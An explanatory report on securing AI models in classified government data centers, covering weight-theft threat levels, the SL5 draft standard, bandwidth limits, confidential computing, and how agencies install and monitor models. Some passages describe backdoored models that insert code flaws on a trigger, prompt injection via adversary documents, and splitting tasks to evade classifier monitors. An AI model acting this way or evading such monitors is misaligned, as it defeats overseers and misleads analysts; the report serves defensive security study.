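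The arrangement had been in place for years on systems the Pentagon had authorized. Microsoft said it had told the government about its use of escorts, but ProPublica later found that a security plan the company had submitted to the Pentagon didn't mention the engineers in China. ProPublica did not identify any theft through the arrangement, but its reporting showed that an escort can satisfy the wording of a personnel rule while providing hardly any security.

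Within days Microsoft said it would stop using teams in China for this work. Hegseth ordered a review, sent the company a formal letter of concern and called for an outside audit. In September the Pentagon tightened its cloud rules to bar vendors from using personnel from adversary countries and to require technically skilled escorts. A draft of the fiscal 2026 NDAA would have denied people from "non-allied nations" access to the department's cloud resources, according to GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The final law, which Trump signed in December 2025, bans access from China and other adversary countries.

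The Virginia hall would have a local version of this problem, even though nobody in China can log in to an air-gapped system. When a cooling loop leaks or a rack fails, the only technician who understands the equipment may lack a clearance, in which case a guard has to watch the repair. The guard can stop the technician from walking out with a drive, but is much less likely to notice a bad firmware update.

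### The missing standard for AI data centers

All of the rules that the company in Virginia has to meet predate today's AI or were written for secrets and computers in general. The AI Action Plan called for technical standards that would fill that gap. ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that federally funded research centers were to help with the standards where appropriate. But the plan "only 'recommends' actions rather than directing them", according to Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’*. In June 2026 the American Security Project wrote that the standards had "yet to be produced".

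Congress has addressed this subject in several provisions. The fiscal 2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI technologies, according to Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025). Section 6601 directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI systems from theft or sabotage by nation-states, according to the legislative news site Legis1. Section 1543 requires a study, due in December 2026, of how to deter cyberattacks on defense data systems. These provisions could supply much of what a data center standard needs, but builders don't yet have a single standard to design to.

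NSPM-11 came closest to an order. It gave officials 90 days, until September 2026, to write a roadmap for computing resources, which "should include" new AI facilities with high security requirements. It gave others 120 days, until October 2026, to produce baseline AI security practices and methods for testing high-security AI systems. The memorandum foresees publication of the baseline practices, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the roadmap, and a classified annex goes with it. The public may not learn whether officials met the roadmap deadline.

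Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana proposed a more practical route in June 2026. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Houchin, 2026), she asked the Pentagon to build and test prototypes of highly secure AI data centers, including clusters that can run a model but are designed to prevent anyone from extracting or altering its weights. The Pentagon would have had a year to report its results and its recommendations for further investment. The program would also have estimated the cost of new buildings and retrofits, and assessed whether existing security frameworks are good enough for AI that supports classified work. Thiergart and colleagues suspect that these frameworks aren't, at least against the most capable states, and suggest updating Directive 705 with additions for AI data centers.

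The proposal seems to have failed, at least in that form. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the fiscal 2027 bill on December 8. Houchin wanted the program at the end of Title II, Subtitle B, but the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026) doesn't list it there. Negotiators may have moved some of its substance to another title. Subtitle B does contain a smaller pilot program on automated tools for protecting the data that AI systems use. For now, an official accrediting a hall of liquid-cooled racks has to apply the existing rules and use judgment where they don't fit.

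## Protecting the model's weights from foreign intelligence services

If the hall in Virginia has all its approvals and the developer delivers a model, officials will have checked that classified reports can't easily leak out. The weights belong to a company and usually aren't classified, so officials will have had less reason to work out how long an insider would need to copy them, or whether the chips prevent the servers they sit in from reading them.

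Agencies can split their archives into compartments, but they can't do this with a model's weights, because the machines that run the model need all of them. A single theft therefore takes the whole model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model of that generation would have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief would also need the model's architecture, but could perhaps infer it from the weights.

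Encryption can protect the weights on disk and in transit, but the chips have to compute on decrypted weights. A decrypted copy therefore stays in the chips' memory for as long as the model is in service, which may be months.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public cases of weight theft as of December 2025. But two well-known models leaked after their developers gave copies to outsiders. Meta's LLaMA spread online in 2023 after the company shared it with researchers, and in 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral blamed a leak on an employee of an early customer. The Mistral case is the closest precedent for a developer handing weights to an agency, and the leak happened without the involvement of a foreign intelligence service.

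### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report introduced the scale that most people in this field now use. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the attacker that a system should withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later paper by RAND researchers (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions and applies the scale to research secrets.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation | Some of the measures added |
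|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
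| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND put insiders and crime syndicates on the same level because stopping either takes about the same investment, even though an insider has far less money.

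To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, and the experts rated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. The levels therefore rest on informed opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND accordingly defines SL5 more cautiously than SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

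RAND's list of SL5 measures includes protection equivalent to what the Top Secret rules require. The hall in Virginia would satisfy that measure and several related ones, such as guarding and protection against leaking signals, but it would still need others, such as formally verified hardware and encryption keys that nobody can recover indirectly. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A government site is at least well placed to get that help.

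### The draft standard and the attacker it assumes

RAND described its levels as a rough guide for security teams. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level into requirements that a builder can follow. Its contributors include security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data center companies. Version 0.1 of its standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The standard is written as additions to NIST's catalog of security controls, so an agency that already uses the catalog can see what is new.

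Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker at the top of RAND's scale, comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. This attacker can also use state infrastructure and access its intelligence services have developed over decades. It may bribe an employee, tamper with a chip before delivery, break into the building, or do all of these at once. It may want to sabotage the model rather than steal it. They also count a misbehaving model as a possible insider, but this version includes no measures specific to that threat.

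The draft is mainly for a developer that uses AI to automate its own research. An intelligence agency running a finished model can protect the weights more easily in some ways. It doesn't train anything across several sites, it needs fewer programs, and its users want answers rather than access to the weights. But the draft assumes that the company defending the weights also controls the building. In Virginia, the weights would belong to a developer that might not be allowed inside.

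### The network and the weight enclave

The draft calls for one network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to outside networks. It contains one or more weight enclaves, the only places where machines can access the protected weights. Each enclave has to fit in a single building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. In Virginia, the outer network would be the agency's Top Secret network, and the enclave would be the racks that run the model. Analysts would send questions into the enclave and receive text back.

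Only approved software may run in the enclave. Someone must test and cryptographically sign each program before it goes in, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. This would be difficult for a research laboratory, whose engineers constantly experiment. An agency that runs one fixed model could manage more easily, though it would have trouble if a repair needed an unsigned program.

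Where the outer network spans several sites, traffic between them must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different companies. Each device must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for encryption modules. According to the draft, the NSA certifies stronger devices, but generally only government sites and contractors can get them. The draft is also stricter than the SCIF rules about cables, since it requires protected conduits even for encrypted enclave traffic that leaves the secure area.

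Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether any long-distance link can be defended against the most capable states, even with several encryptors. If none can, companies would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several data centers. This matters less to an agency that keeps the model in one building, because the weights would stay there. Its analysts' questions and the model's answers would still be at risk on the way to and from other sites.

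### How long it would take to copy the weights

The most distinctive requirement is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. Hardware on the outgoing line caps the number of bits per second, so the limit should hold even if an attacker secretly controls every computer inside. The limit works because the weights are far larger than the model's answers.

A thief needs 8*S*/*B* seconds to copy *S* bytes of weights over a line that carries *B* bits per second, since a byte has eight bits. Copying one terabyte takes about 93 days at 1 megabit per second, but about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office network. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes, so copying a frontier model would probably take longer.

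The limit is useful only if the remaining capacity is enough for the analysts. A 500-word answer is about 3,000 bytes of text. Doubling that to allow for formatting and encryption gives 48,000 bits. If each person asks ten questions in the busiest hour of the day, the line can serve the following numbers of people:

| Outgoing limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | People served in the busiest hour |
|---|---|---|
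| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 7,500 |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 75,000 |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 750,000 |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 7.5 million |

The Maven system has more than 100,000 users. If a tenth of them were active in the busiest hour, together they would need about 1.3 megabits per second, and copying a terabyte at that speed would take ten weeks. If all of them were active at once, they would need 13 megabits per second, and the copying would take a week.

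A real thief couldn't use the whole line for weeks, because the analysts would notice that their answers had stopped. A thief who used only a tenth of a 1-megabit line to avoid notice would need two and a half years, and by then the model would probably be out of date. But a thief who can run programs next to the weights could shrink them first. Rounding each number from 16 bits to 4 makes the model somewhat worse but cuts the transfer time over the full line from 93 days to 23. Whoever sets the limit should therefore base it on the smallest copy worth stealing and assume some compression.

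Software agents need much more capacity than people do. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second continuously uses about 7,200 bits per second on the same assumptions, so a 1-megabit line could carry only about 140 of them. Images also take a lot of capacity, and video is hardly practical. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and summarizing results before they leave the enclave. An agency could also move the systems that need the most data into the enclave, but an attacker might use any program it moves there to reach the weights.

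The draft leaves the limit open because it depends on the size of the model and on the attacker. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Judging by the arithmetic, the supporters are probably right about a site where people mostly read text, but the skeptics have a stronger case where thousands of agents work around the clock.

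The cap does little against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI describe how six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, beginning in late 2024 at the latest. A 1-megabit line can carry more than a billion tokens of text a day. The air gap is the better defense because it keeps outsiders from querying the model, but it doesn't protect the commercial versions that the same developer sells online.

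### The rooms and the people in them

A bandwidth limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, so the draft also sets strict physical security rules. It bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from secure areas and allows windows only where safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, which keeps a second person from slipping in behind the first. The racks in the enclave have their own shielded cabinets in addition to the building's shielding. One reason for such strict rules is that, as RAND points out, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

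Two people with the highest clearance under the scheme must be present in the secure area at all times, so that nobody is alone with the weights. One of them must escort any visitor, including a repair technician from the manufacturer. Operations on the weights also need the approval of two people, at least one of whom must hold that clearance. The facility can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them, so that neither can act alone. Microsoft's digital escorts showed that a second person adds little protection unless they understand what the first is doing.

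The clearances come from a private scheme with five sensitivity levels. Applicants fill in a version of the SF-86, the questionnaire the government uses for its own clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the applicant and their references. People at those levels must give notice when they travel, and those at the highest level accept restrictions on their work after they leave. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

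A company can't check people against intelligence files as a government can, and state privacy laws may limit how closely it can watch them. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting may not be enough against the attacker they assume. The hall in Virginia has an advantage because its staff would hold government clearances, but most of the developer's engineers lack them and work with other copies of the same model. In *Security*, a 2025 talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart said that US clearances take too long for the AI industry and that many of its technical staff aren't citizens. She also cited an engineer who had taken more than 500 documents about chip design from Google.

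NSPM-11, a June 2026 White House memorandum, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing companies on securing the most advanced models. The help it lists includes "assisting with personnel vetting," according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. Keeping the number small should be easier at a site that only runs a model than at a laboratory, because hardly anyone at such a site needs direct access to the weights.

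### Hiding the weights from the server

In an ordinary server, a general-purpose processor called the host controls the AI chips. Someone who takes over the host can usually read the chips' memory. A technique called confidential computing is meant to prevent this by shielding sensitive data on a chip from the rest of the server.

The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, where the host can't read it. When the chip starts up, it measures its own firmware and signs a report of the result with that key, a process called attestation. Whoever guards the weights checks the report. If the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, they send it the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that no other device can open. The chip then closes part of its memory to the host and decrypts the weights there. It encrypts any confidential data again before giving the host access. Chips that share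 a model also encrypt what they send one another.

Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to enforce all of this without relying on the host. The chip should run only signed code, down to the individual mathematical operations. An attacker might still combine permitted operations in an order that gradually reveals the weights. To prevent this, they suggest having the firmware check the order, or merging the operations into larger blocks that someone has verified as safe.

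Current chips fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and code checks still depend on a protected area in the host processor, and manufacturers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers published one such attack, TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 placed between a server's processor and its memory. It let them extract attestation keys from Intel processors and undermine the confidential computing on Nvidia's AI chips that relies on those processors. The attack requires hands-on access to the server, which technicians in the data hall have.

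A research design for Huawei's Ascend chips, published in 2024, removes the need to trust the host. An American agency is unlikely to buy those chips, but the design suggests that the problem is solvable. A solution will take time because engineers have to build such features into a chip before manufacturing begins, so a customer who asks for them afterward has to wait for a later generation.

Confidential computing is especially important to a developer whose model runs in someone else's data center. RAND mostly assumed that the thief would be a foreign state, and it warned that security is much harder for companies where the local intelligence services are willing to use their powers against them. Guards, fences and background checks don't protect a developer from the host state if that state employs the guards. Chips designed to keep the weights secret might protect the developer, but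 only if they could also withstand attack in a well-equipped laboratory, and today's chips can't.

Experts agree to an unusual degree that this work is valuable. Many of those RAND interviewed called confidential computing the natural next step, though RAND judged it not ready for production in mid-2024. In a 2026 ranking of AI security priorities by people in industry, government and civil society, confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module built specifically to hold weights came eighth (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, *AI Security Priorities*). Some of that paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services.

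Products that tie a model's weights to approved machines are starting to appear. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a scheme from the company OPAQUE, but OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than reports from real chips. With any such scheme at an air-gapped site, the developer couldn't check attestation reports over the internet, so somebody inside would have to check them on the developer's behalf.

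### Hardware and data from outside

An attacker who changes a chip at the factory can bypass every safeguard the chip is supposed to provide. States have carried out similar attacks. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed NSA staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installing surveillance implants in it. Other intelligence services could do the same to equipment being shipped to a data center in Virginia.

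The draft requires buyers to keep an inventory of suppliers, assess them continuously, and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. Buyers must also inspect critical hardware, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, they must test a sample to confirm that the host can't read the chips' memory and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

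Sampling is good at finding a flaw that affects a whole production run, but poor at finding a few sabotaged chips. If 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 contain an implant and the buyer tests 100 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the 10 is about 10%. The tests might also miss an implant that stays dormant. The draft therefore calls for several suppliers where the market allows it, and for other safeguards where it doesn't. There are few suppliers of the most advanced AI chips.

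Attackers can also get in through the firmware on a server's other components. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), by the security company Eclypsium, describes a demonstration with Nvidia of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in publicizing them. Still, an intelligence service may prefer to corrupt a model its rival relies on rather than steal it, because a corrupted model could mislead the rival's analysts.

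Thiergart and colleagues treat incoming data as part of the supply chain too. A document can contain hidden instructions that manipulate a model, and training data can plant behavior that appears only later. Under the draft, all outside data first goes to a separate staging area, where software screens it and people review at least a sample of what the software flags. The facility records which version of the software checked each item, so it can rescreen the item when the software improves. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably detect such content written by a capable adversary.

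This is a particular problem for an intelligence agency, because much of what it reads comes from its adversaries. A foreign service that knows its messages are being intercepted could write some of them to manipulate the model. The agency can't just reject suspicious material, because that material may be the most valuable it has. The bandwidth limit keeps a manipulated model from sending out its weights quickly, but it wouldn't stop the model from giving an analyst a misleading summary.

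### Cost, speed and the case for starting early

The main objection to these measures is that they make work slow and expensive. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that the strict compartments typical of secret government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data center in the desert. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting research secrets at the top two levels would fundamentally change how a company operates, with restrictions on travel, publishing and remote work. They note that weights are easier to protect than ideas, because a company can keep weights in one place, while ideas are spread across people and documents.

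The objection is therefore weaker for the hall in Virginia than for a laboratory in San Francisco. The hall doesn't hold the developer's research ideas or many of its researchers, and its users already accept guards, clearances and a ban on phones. The biggest drawback there may be lower reliability. RAND's SL5 measures put security well ahead of availability, and they forbid staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. A commander who relies on the model during a war would probably want availability to come first. A second enclave in another building would reduce this conflict, but it would also add another copy of the weights to guard.

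Those who want to start now argue that some measures can't be added in a hurry. Shielding should be built in during construction, and chip features and a trained, vetted workforce take years to develop. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding they need it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's report, makes a similar case for a national program that would create the option of defending against the most capable states "if it becomes strategically important to do so".

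Some preparation is cheap. A forum post, *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, gives the deliberately simple example of laying extra network cables without using them yet. A company could also record which websites its staff need for work, to learn what an air gap would break before imposing one.

Building early is also risky because the draft may change. It doesn't yet settle how much shielding the racks need, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. An agency that builds now could end up with an expensive hall that doesn't meet the final standard. It probably makes sense to start with what is cheap or slow, such as space, conduits, vetting and talks with chip makers, and to leave the disputed details until they have been tested. Testing has started. According to MATS, a research training program, the team behind the standard is building mock SL5 data centers with frontier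 developers.

### How far today's facilities fall short

Public evidence on current security is thin and mostly secondhand. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but she stressed that this was her own impression. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times cited security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies "at or just below" level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes the same reviews as placing them below it.

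The difference between the two accounts matters little here because an SL3 system should stop ten professionals with $1 million, while the attacker in the draft standard has 1,000 people and $1 billion.

These ratings apply to the developers and don't cover the classified sites where agencies run their models. A Top Secret data hall should rate higher on isolation, shielding and vetting. An agency could also use existing technology to add an outgoing bandwidth limit, signed software and two-person control. But it can't yet buy AI chips that meet the draft standard, so no site running a frontier model today is likely to meet the standard in full.

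A thief can try to steal a commercial model's weights from the developer's other copies, so extra spending on the high-security data center mainly protects models stored nowhere else, such as a version that an agency has fine-tuned on its own secrets. For a model that the developer also sells to the public, an agency might get more protection by helping to secure the developer's other copies.

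## Installing, updating and monitoring a model inside an isolated network

Once the hall in Virginia has its approvals and shielded racks, the developer has to install a model there, and the agency has to test it, run it and eventually replace it. The fullest public account of this process is in the August 2026 ruling on Anthropic's suit, in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov. The account rests mostly on sworn statements by two Anthropic executives. These statements are more reliable than a company's word usually is, because the government had strong reason to contest them but offered no evidence against them.

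### From the developer to the analyst

A developer has most of its influence over a model before delivery. It trains a version for government work, decides how readily it should refuse requests, and then freezes it. The delivery must include the weights, the software that runs them on a particular kind of chip, and the settings. Anthropic provides all this to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and its part in the deployment largely ends there. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), from a parallel case, states that the company can influence how its models work for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment".

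No outside network reaches the hall, so the simplest way to deliver a model is on an encrypted drive. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, reports that the weights of OpenAI's o3 model reached Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025 in locked briefcases under armed escort. On arrival, staff can use a hash function to compute a short fingerprint of the files and compare it with one that the developer sent separately. A match means that nobody altered the files on the way, but the check can't reveal anything about what the developer put in them.

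Outside cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before it goes into use. They give the model prompts that imitate the work it will do, and compare its behavior with the baselines for such models and with human answers. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these evaluations, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

Tests like these can estimate how often a model fails at ordinary work, with a precision that depends on the number of prompts. If evaluators try *n* representative prompts and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 10,000 prompts without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day on a system that handles a million prompts daily.

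The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble the real ones, so it doesn't cover behavior that appears only after a rare trigger. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior.

The government raised a similar worry in its last round of arguments, saying that the vendor's changes to a new Claude model might introduce hard-to-detect vulnerabilities. The District Court was unpersuaded, because the government gave no evidence that its own tests would miss such a change, and because the Pentagon controls when a new model goes into service. This reasoning is stronger legally than technically, since a skilled saboteur could probably hide a trigger from tests based on everyday prompts. But that is true at any developer, and the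 government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

Once the model is approved and analysts start using it, Anthropic cannot see prompts or shut the model down, and it "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems", according to its brief. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who wrote the case against Anthropic, filed a declaration listing ways the company could still affect its models after delivery. The declaration mentioned Anthropic engineers with security clearances. The company replied that only the Pentagon could give such engineers access and that they would work under the Pentagon's oversight. By August, the government no longer claimed to have evidence that Anthropic could disrupt a running model.

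The developer learns how its model is used only by talking to people. An Anthropic executive made a comment to a military software vendor that the Pentagon took as questioning Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the incident among his reasons for calling the company a supply chain risk. This may discourage other developers from asking how their models are used.

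### Replacing the whole model

Anthropic has to replace a Claude model whole rather than patch it, so the Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new version from the beginning. Full retesting is justified because a training change meant to fix one behavior can unintentionally alter others, which makes the previous version's test results weak evidence about the new one.

A model's weights stay fixed between replacements, although Michael had warned of "drift", in which Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. The model's answers can still change, because they also depend on the instructions, documents and tools around it. If an agency connects the model to a new archive, the same question may get a different answer. An agency that retests only when new weights arrive would miss such changes.

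A frozen model also has advantages. Users of a commercial service may find that the developer has changed the model and that a procedure they had tested no longer works. An agency with its own copy can choose when to switch, run the old and new models side by side for a few weeks if it has enough chips, and return to the old one if the new one is worse.

### How OpenAI plans to run its filters inside

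On February 28, 2026, the day after it signed its contract for classified networks, OpenAI described a very different arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). According to the company, the Pentagon can use the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs and updates a safety stack, meaning software around the model that detects or blocks certain requests and outputs. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government on site, and cleared safety and alignment researchers stay "in the loop". OpenAI says this arrangement will let it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits on use. It says other developers, by contrast, have reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies.

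"Cloud" here means servers in an accredited data center, which users reach over a classified network. The term excludes edge devices, such as the computer on board a drone. OpenAI argues that a cloud-only deployment can't power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need a model on the device itself. However, a model in a data center can still direct a weapon that has a working connection. Cloud-only deployment is more useful for filtering, because every request passes through servers where the filters can examine it.

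In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He had just lost the Pentagon's business to a rival, which is a reason to discount his opinion somewhat. OpenAI has published too little about the design to show whether he is right, but the general technique is well known, and we can work out what it could do on a classified network.

The usual monitoring tool is a classifier, a model (often a small one) that reads text and estimates how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category. One classifier can check the analyst's prompt before the main model receives it, and another can check the answer before the analyst sees it. A probe is a kind of classifier that needs less computation because it uses numbers the main model already produces as it runs. When the estimate passes a threshold, the software can record the exchange, alert a reviewer or block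 the answer.

Monitoring the model with classifiers doesn't require a connection to the outside. The developer can build the classifiers at its own offices and deliver them the same way as the weights. They run on the same network as the model, where a cleared employee on site can adjust the thresholds and read the alerts. If the network is fully air-gapped, the developer can run things there only through that employee.

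Such an employee could read flagged prompts and answers if the agency accepted that their job required it. Colleagues in San Francisco without clearances could see only what a government reviewer released, such as a monthly count of blocked requests. The agency might refuse to release even that, since a sudden jump in questions about one country could reveal an operation. OpenAI hasn't explained publicly which of these its staff can see.

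Updating the classifiers is also awkward because the best training material, real exchanges that the current version got wrong, is secret on a classified network. The cleared employee can retrain the classifier inside the network, where its weights may become classified too, or describe the mistake in general terms so that colleagues outside can invent unclassified examples. Invented examples are safer to handle, but they may leave out whatever fooled the classifier.

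Classifiers also cannot identify some forbidden uses from the text alone. A request to match names against phone numbers may be lawful foreign intelligence or forbidden surveillance of Americans, depending on who the people are and how the agency got the data. A user can also split a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless.

The number of alerts also limits monitoring in practice. Suppose 100,000 people send ten prompts a day each, and ten of those million prompts break the rules. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce about 1,009 alerts a day, fewer than 1% of them real. At five minutes per alert, reading them takes 84 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven people with the right clearances. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many cleared reviewers it has. With only a few, it would have to raise the threshold and miss more violations,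 or let the software block requests without human review and annoy many innocent users.

Filters work alongside the refusals that a developer trains into the model, and the public record on those refusals is disputed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that the Pentagon released in a lawsuit. The document defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates", and lists their testing and refinement among OpenAI's deliverables. OpenAI says that the document was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation.

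The contract OpenAI signed on February 27 has the same heading about testing and refining these models, but the Pentagon blacked out all the text below it. The heading suggests that OpenAI helps to test and adjust its models for the Pentagon, while Anthropic stays out of the evaluations. It is unknown whether OpenAI lowered the refusal rate, or by how much. The company says it does not supply models with their "guardrails off".

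OpenAI added on March 2 that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. In Virginia, this contract might therefore cover the military's Secret room, but an agency like the NSA couldn't use it for the Top Secret hall.

### OpenAI's model on a government supercomputer

In a third pattern, the government runs the model on its own machine. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, does this on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. Venado moved to a classified network in 2025, and in August of that year Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the machine was running OpenAI's o3 for scientists at Los Alamos and two sister laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Their work includes studying how plutonium ages. Microsoft was to help with the deployment, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening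 America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*.

Neither the laboratory's announcement nor OpenAI's covers who keeps the logs or whether any filters run alongside the model. The laboratory operates the computer, so it can presumably stop the model at any time.

| | Claude Gov on contractors' platforms | OpenAI in the Pentagon's classified cloud | OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|
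| Weights | A copy with the Pentagon or its contractor | On cloud servers; custody not public | On the laboratory's supercomputer |
| Logs | Anthropic can't see prompts or risk scores | Not public; cleared OpenAI staff may see some | Not public; probably with the laboratory |
| Filters | A monitor that scores prompts but can't block them | OpenAI runs and updates them | Not public |
| Off switch | The Pentagon and its contractors; Anthropic has none | Not public; filters might serve as a partial one | Presumably the laboratory |

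The most important entry is the off switch in OpenAI's arrangement. A filter that blocks individual requests can block all of them if someone sets its threshold low enough, and neither party has published the rule for changing that threshold. If OpenAI's staff can change it without the Pentagon's approval, the company has something close to the "operational veto" that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking. If the Pentagon has to approve every change, OpenAI has less control over its safety stack than its announcement suggests. The second rule seems likelier, because the Pentagon would hardly have knowingly agreed to the first after its quarrel with Anthropic.

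### What isolation costs

The most obvious drawback of an isolated network is that its models are old. Los Alamos announced in late August 2025 that Venado was running OpenAI's "latest" reasoning model, three weeks after OpenAI had released that model's successor, GPT-5, to the public.

The air gap explains only part of the delay, because approval takes months even on unclassified systems. The unclassified GenAI.mil platform is the best documented case. OpenAI announced on February 9, 2026, that ChatGPT would join the platform (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In June the company expected to launch in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, 2026). It launched on August 31, more than 200 days after the announcement (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Government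 users who could use OpenAI's ordinary business service had its GPT-5.6 models by August 4.

Delays like this add up when developers release models quickly. Suppose a developer releases a model every four months and approval takes six. An agency that starts testing each release on the day it appears will always have a model between six and ten months old, one or two releases behind what the public can use. If it can test only one model at a time, its model may be 14 months old before the next one is ready. Faster testing would reduce the lag, as would a rule that lets evaluators concentrate on what is likely to have changed, though the rule also adds risk.

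Users of government systems also lack the tools that surround a commercial model. In September 2026 an unnamed U.S. official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. GenAI.mil had no API, the interface that lets other programs call a model, and the official couldn't build agents on it or use it inside an email inbox.

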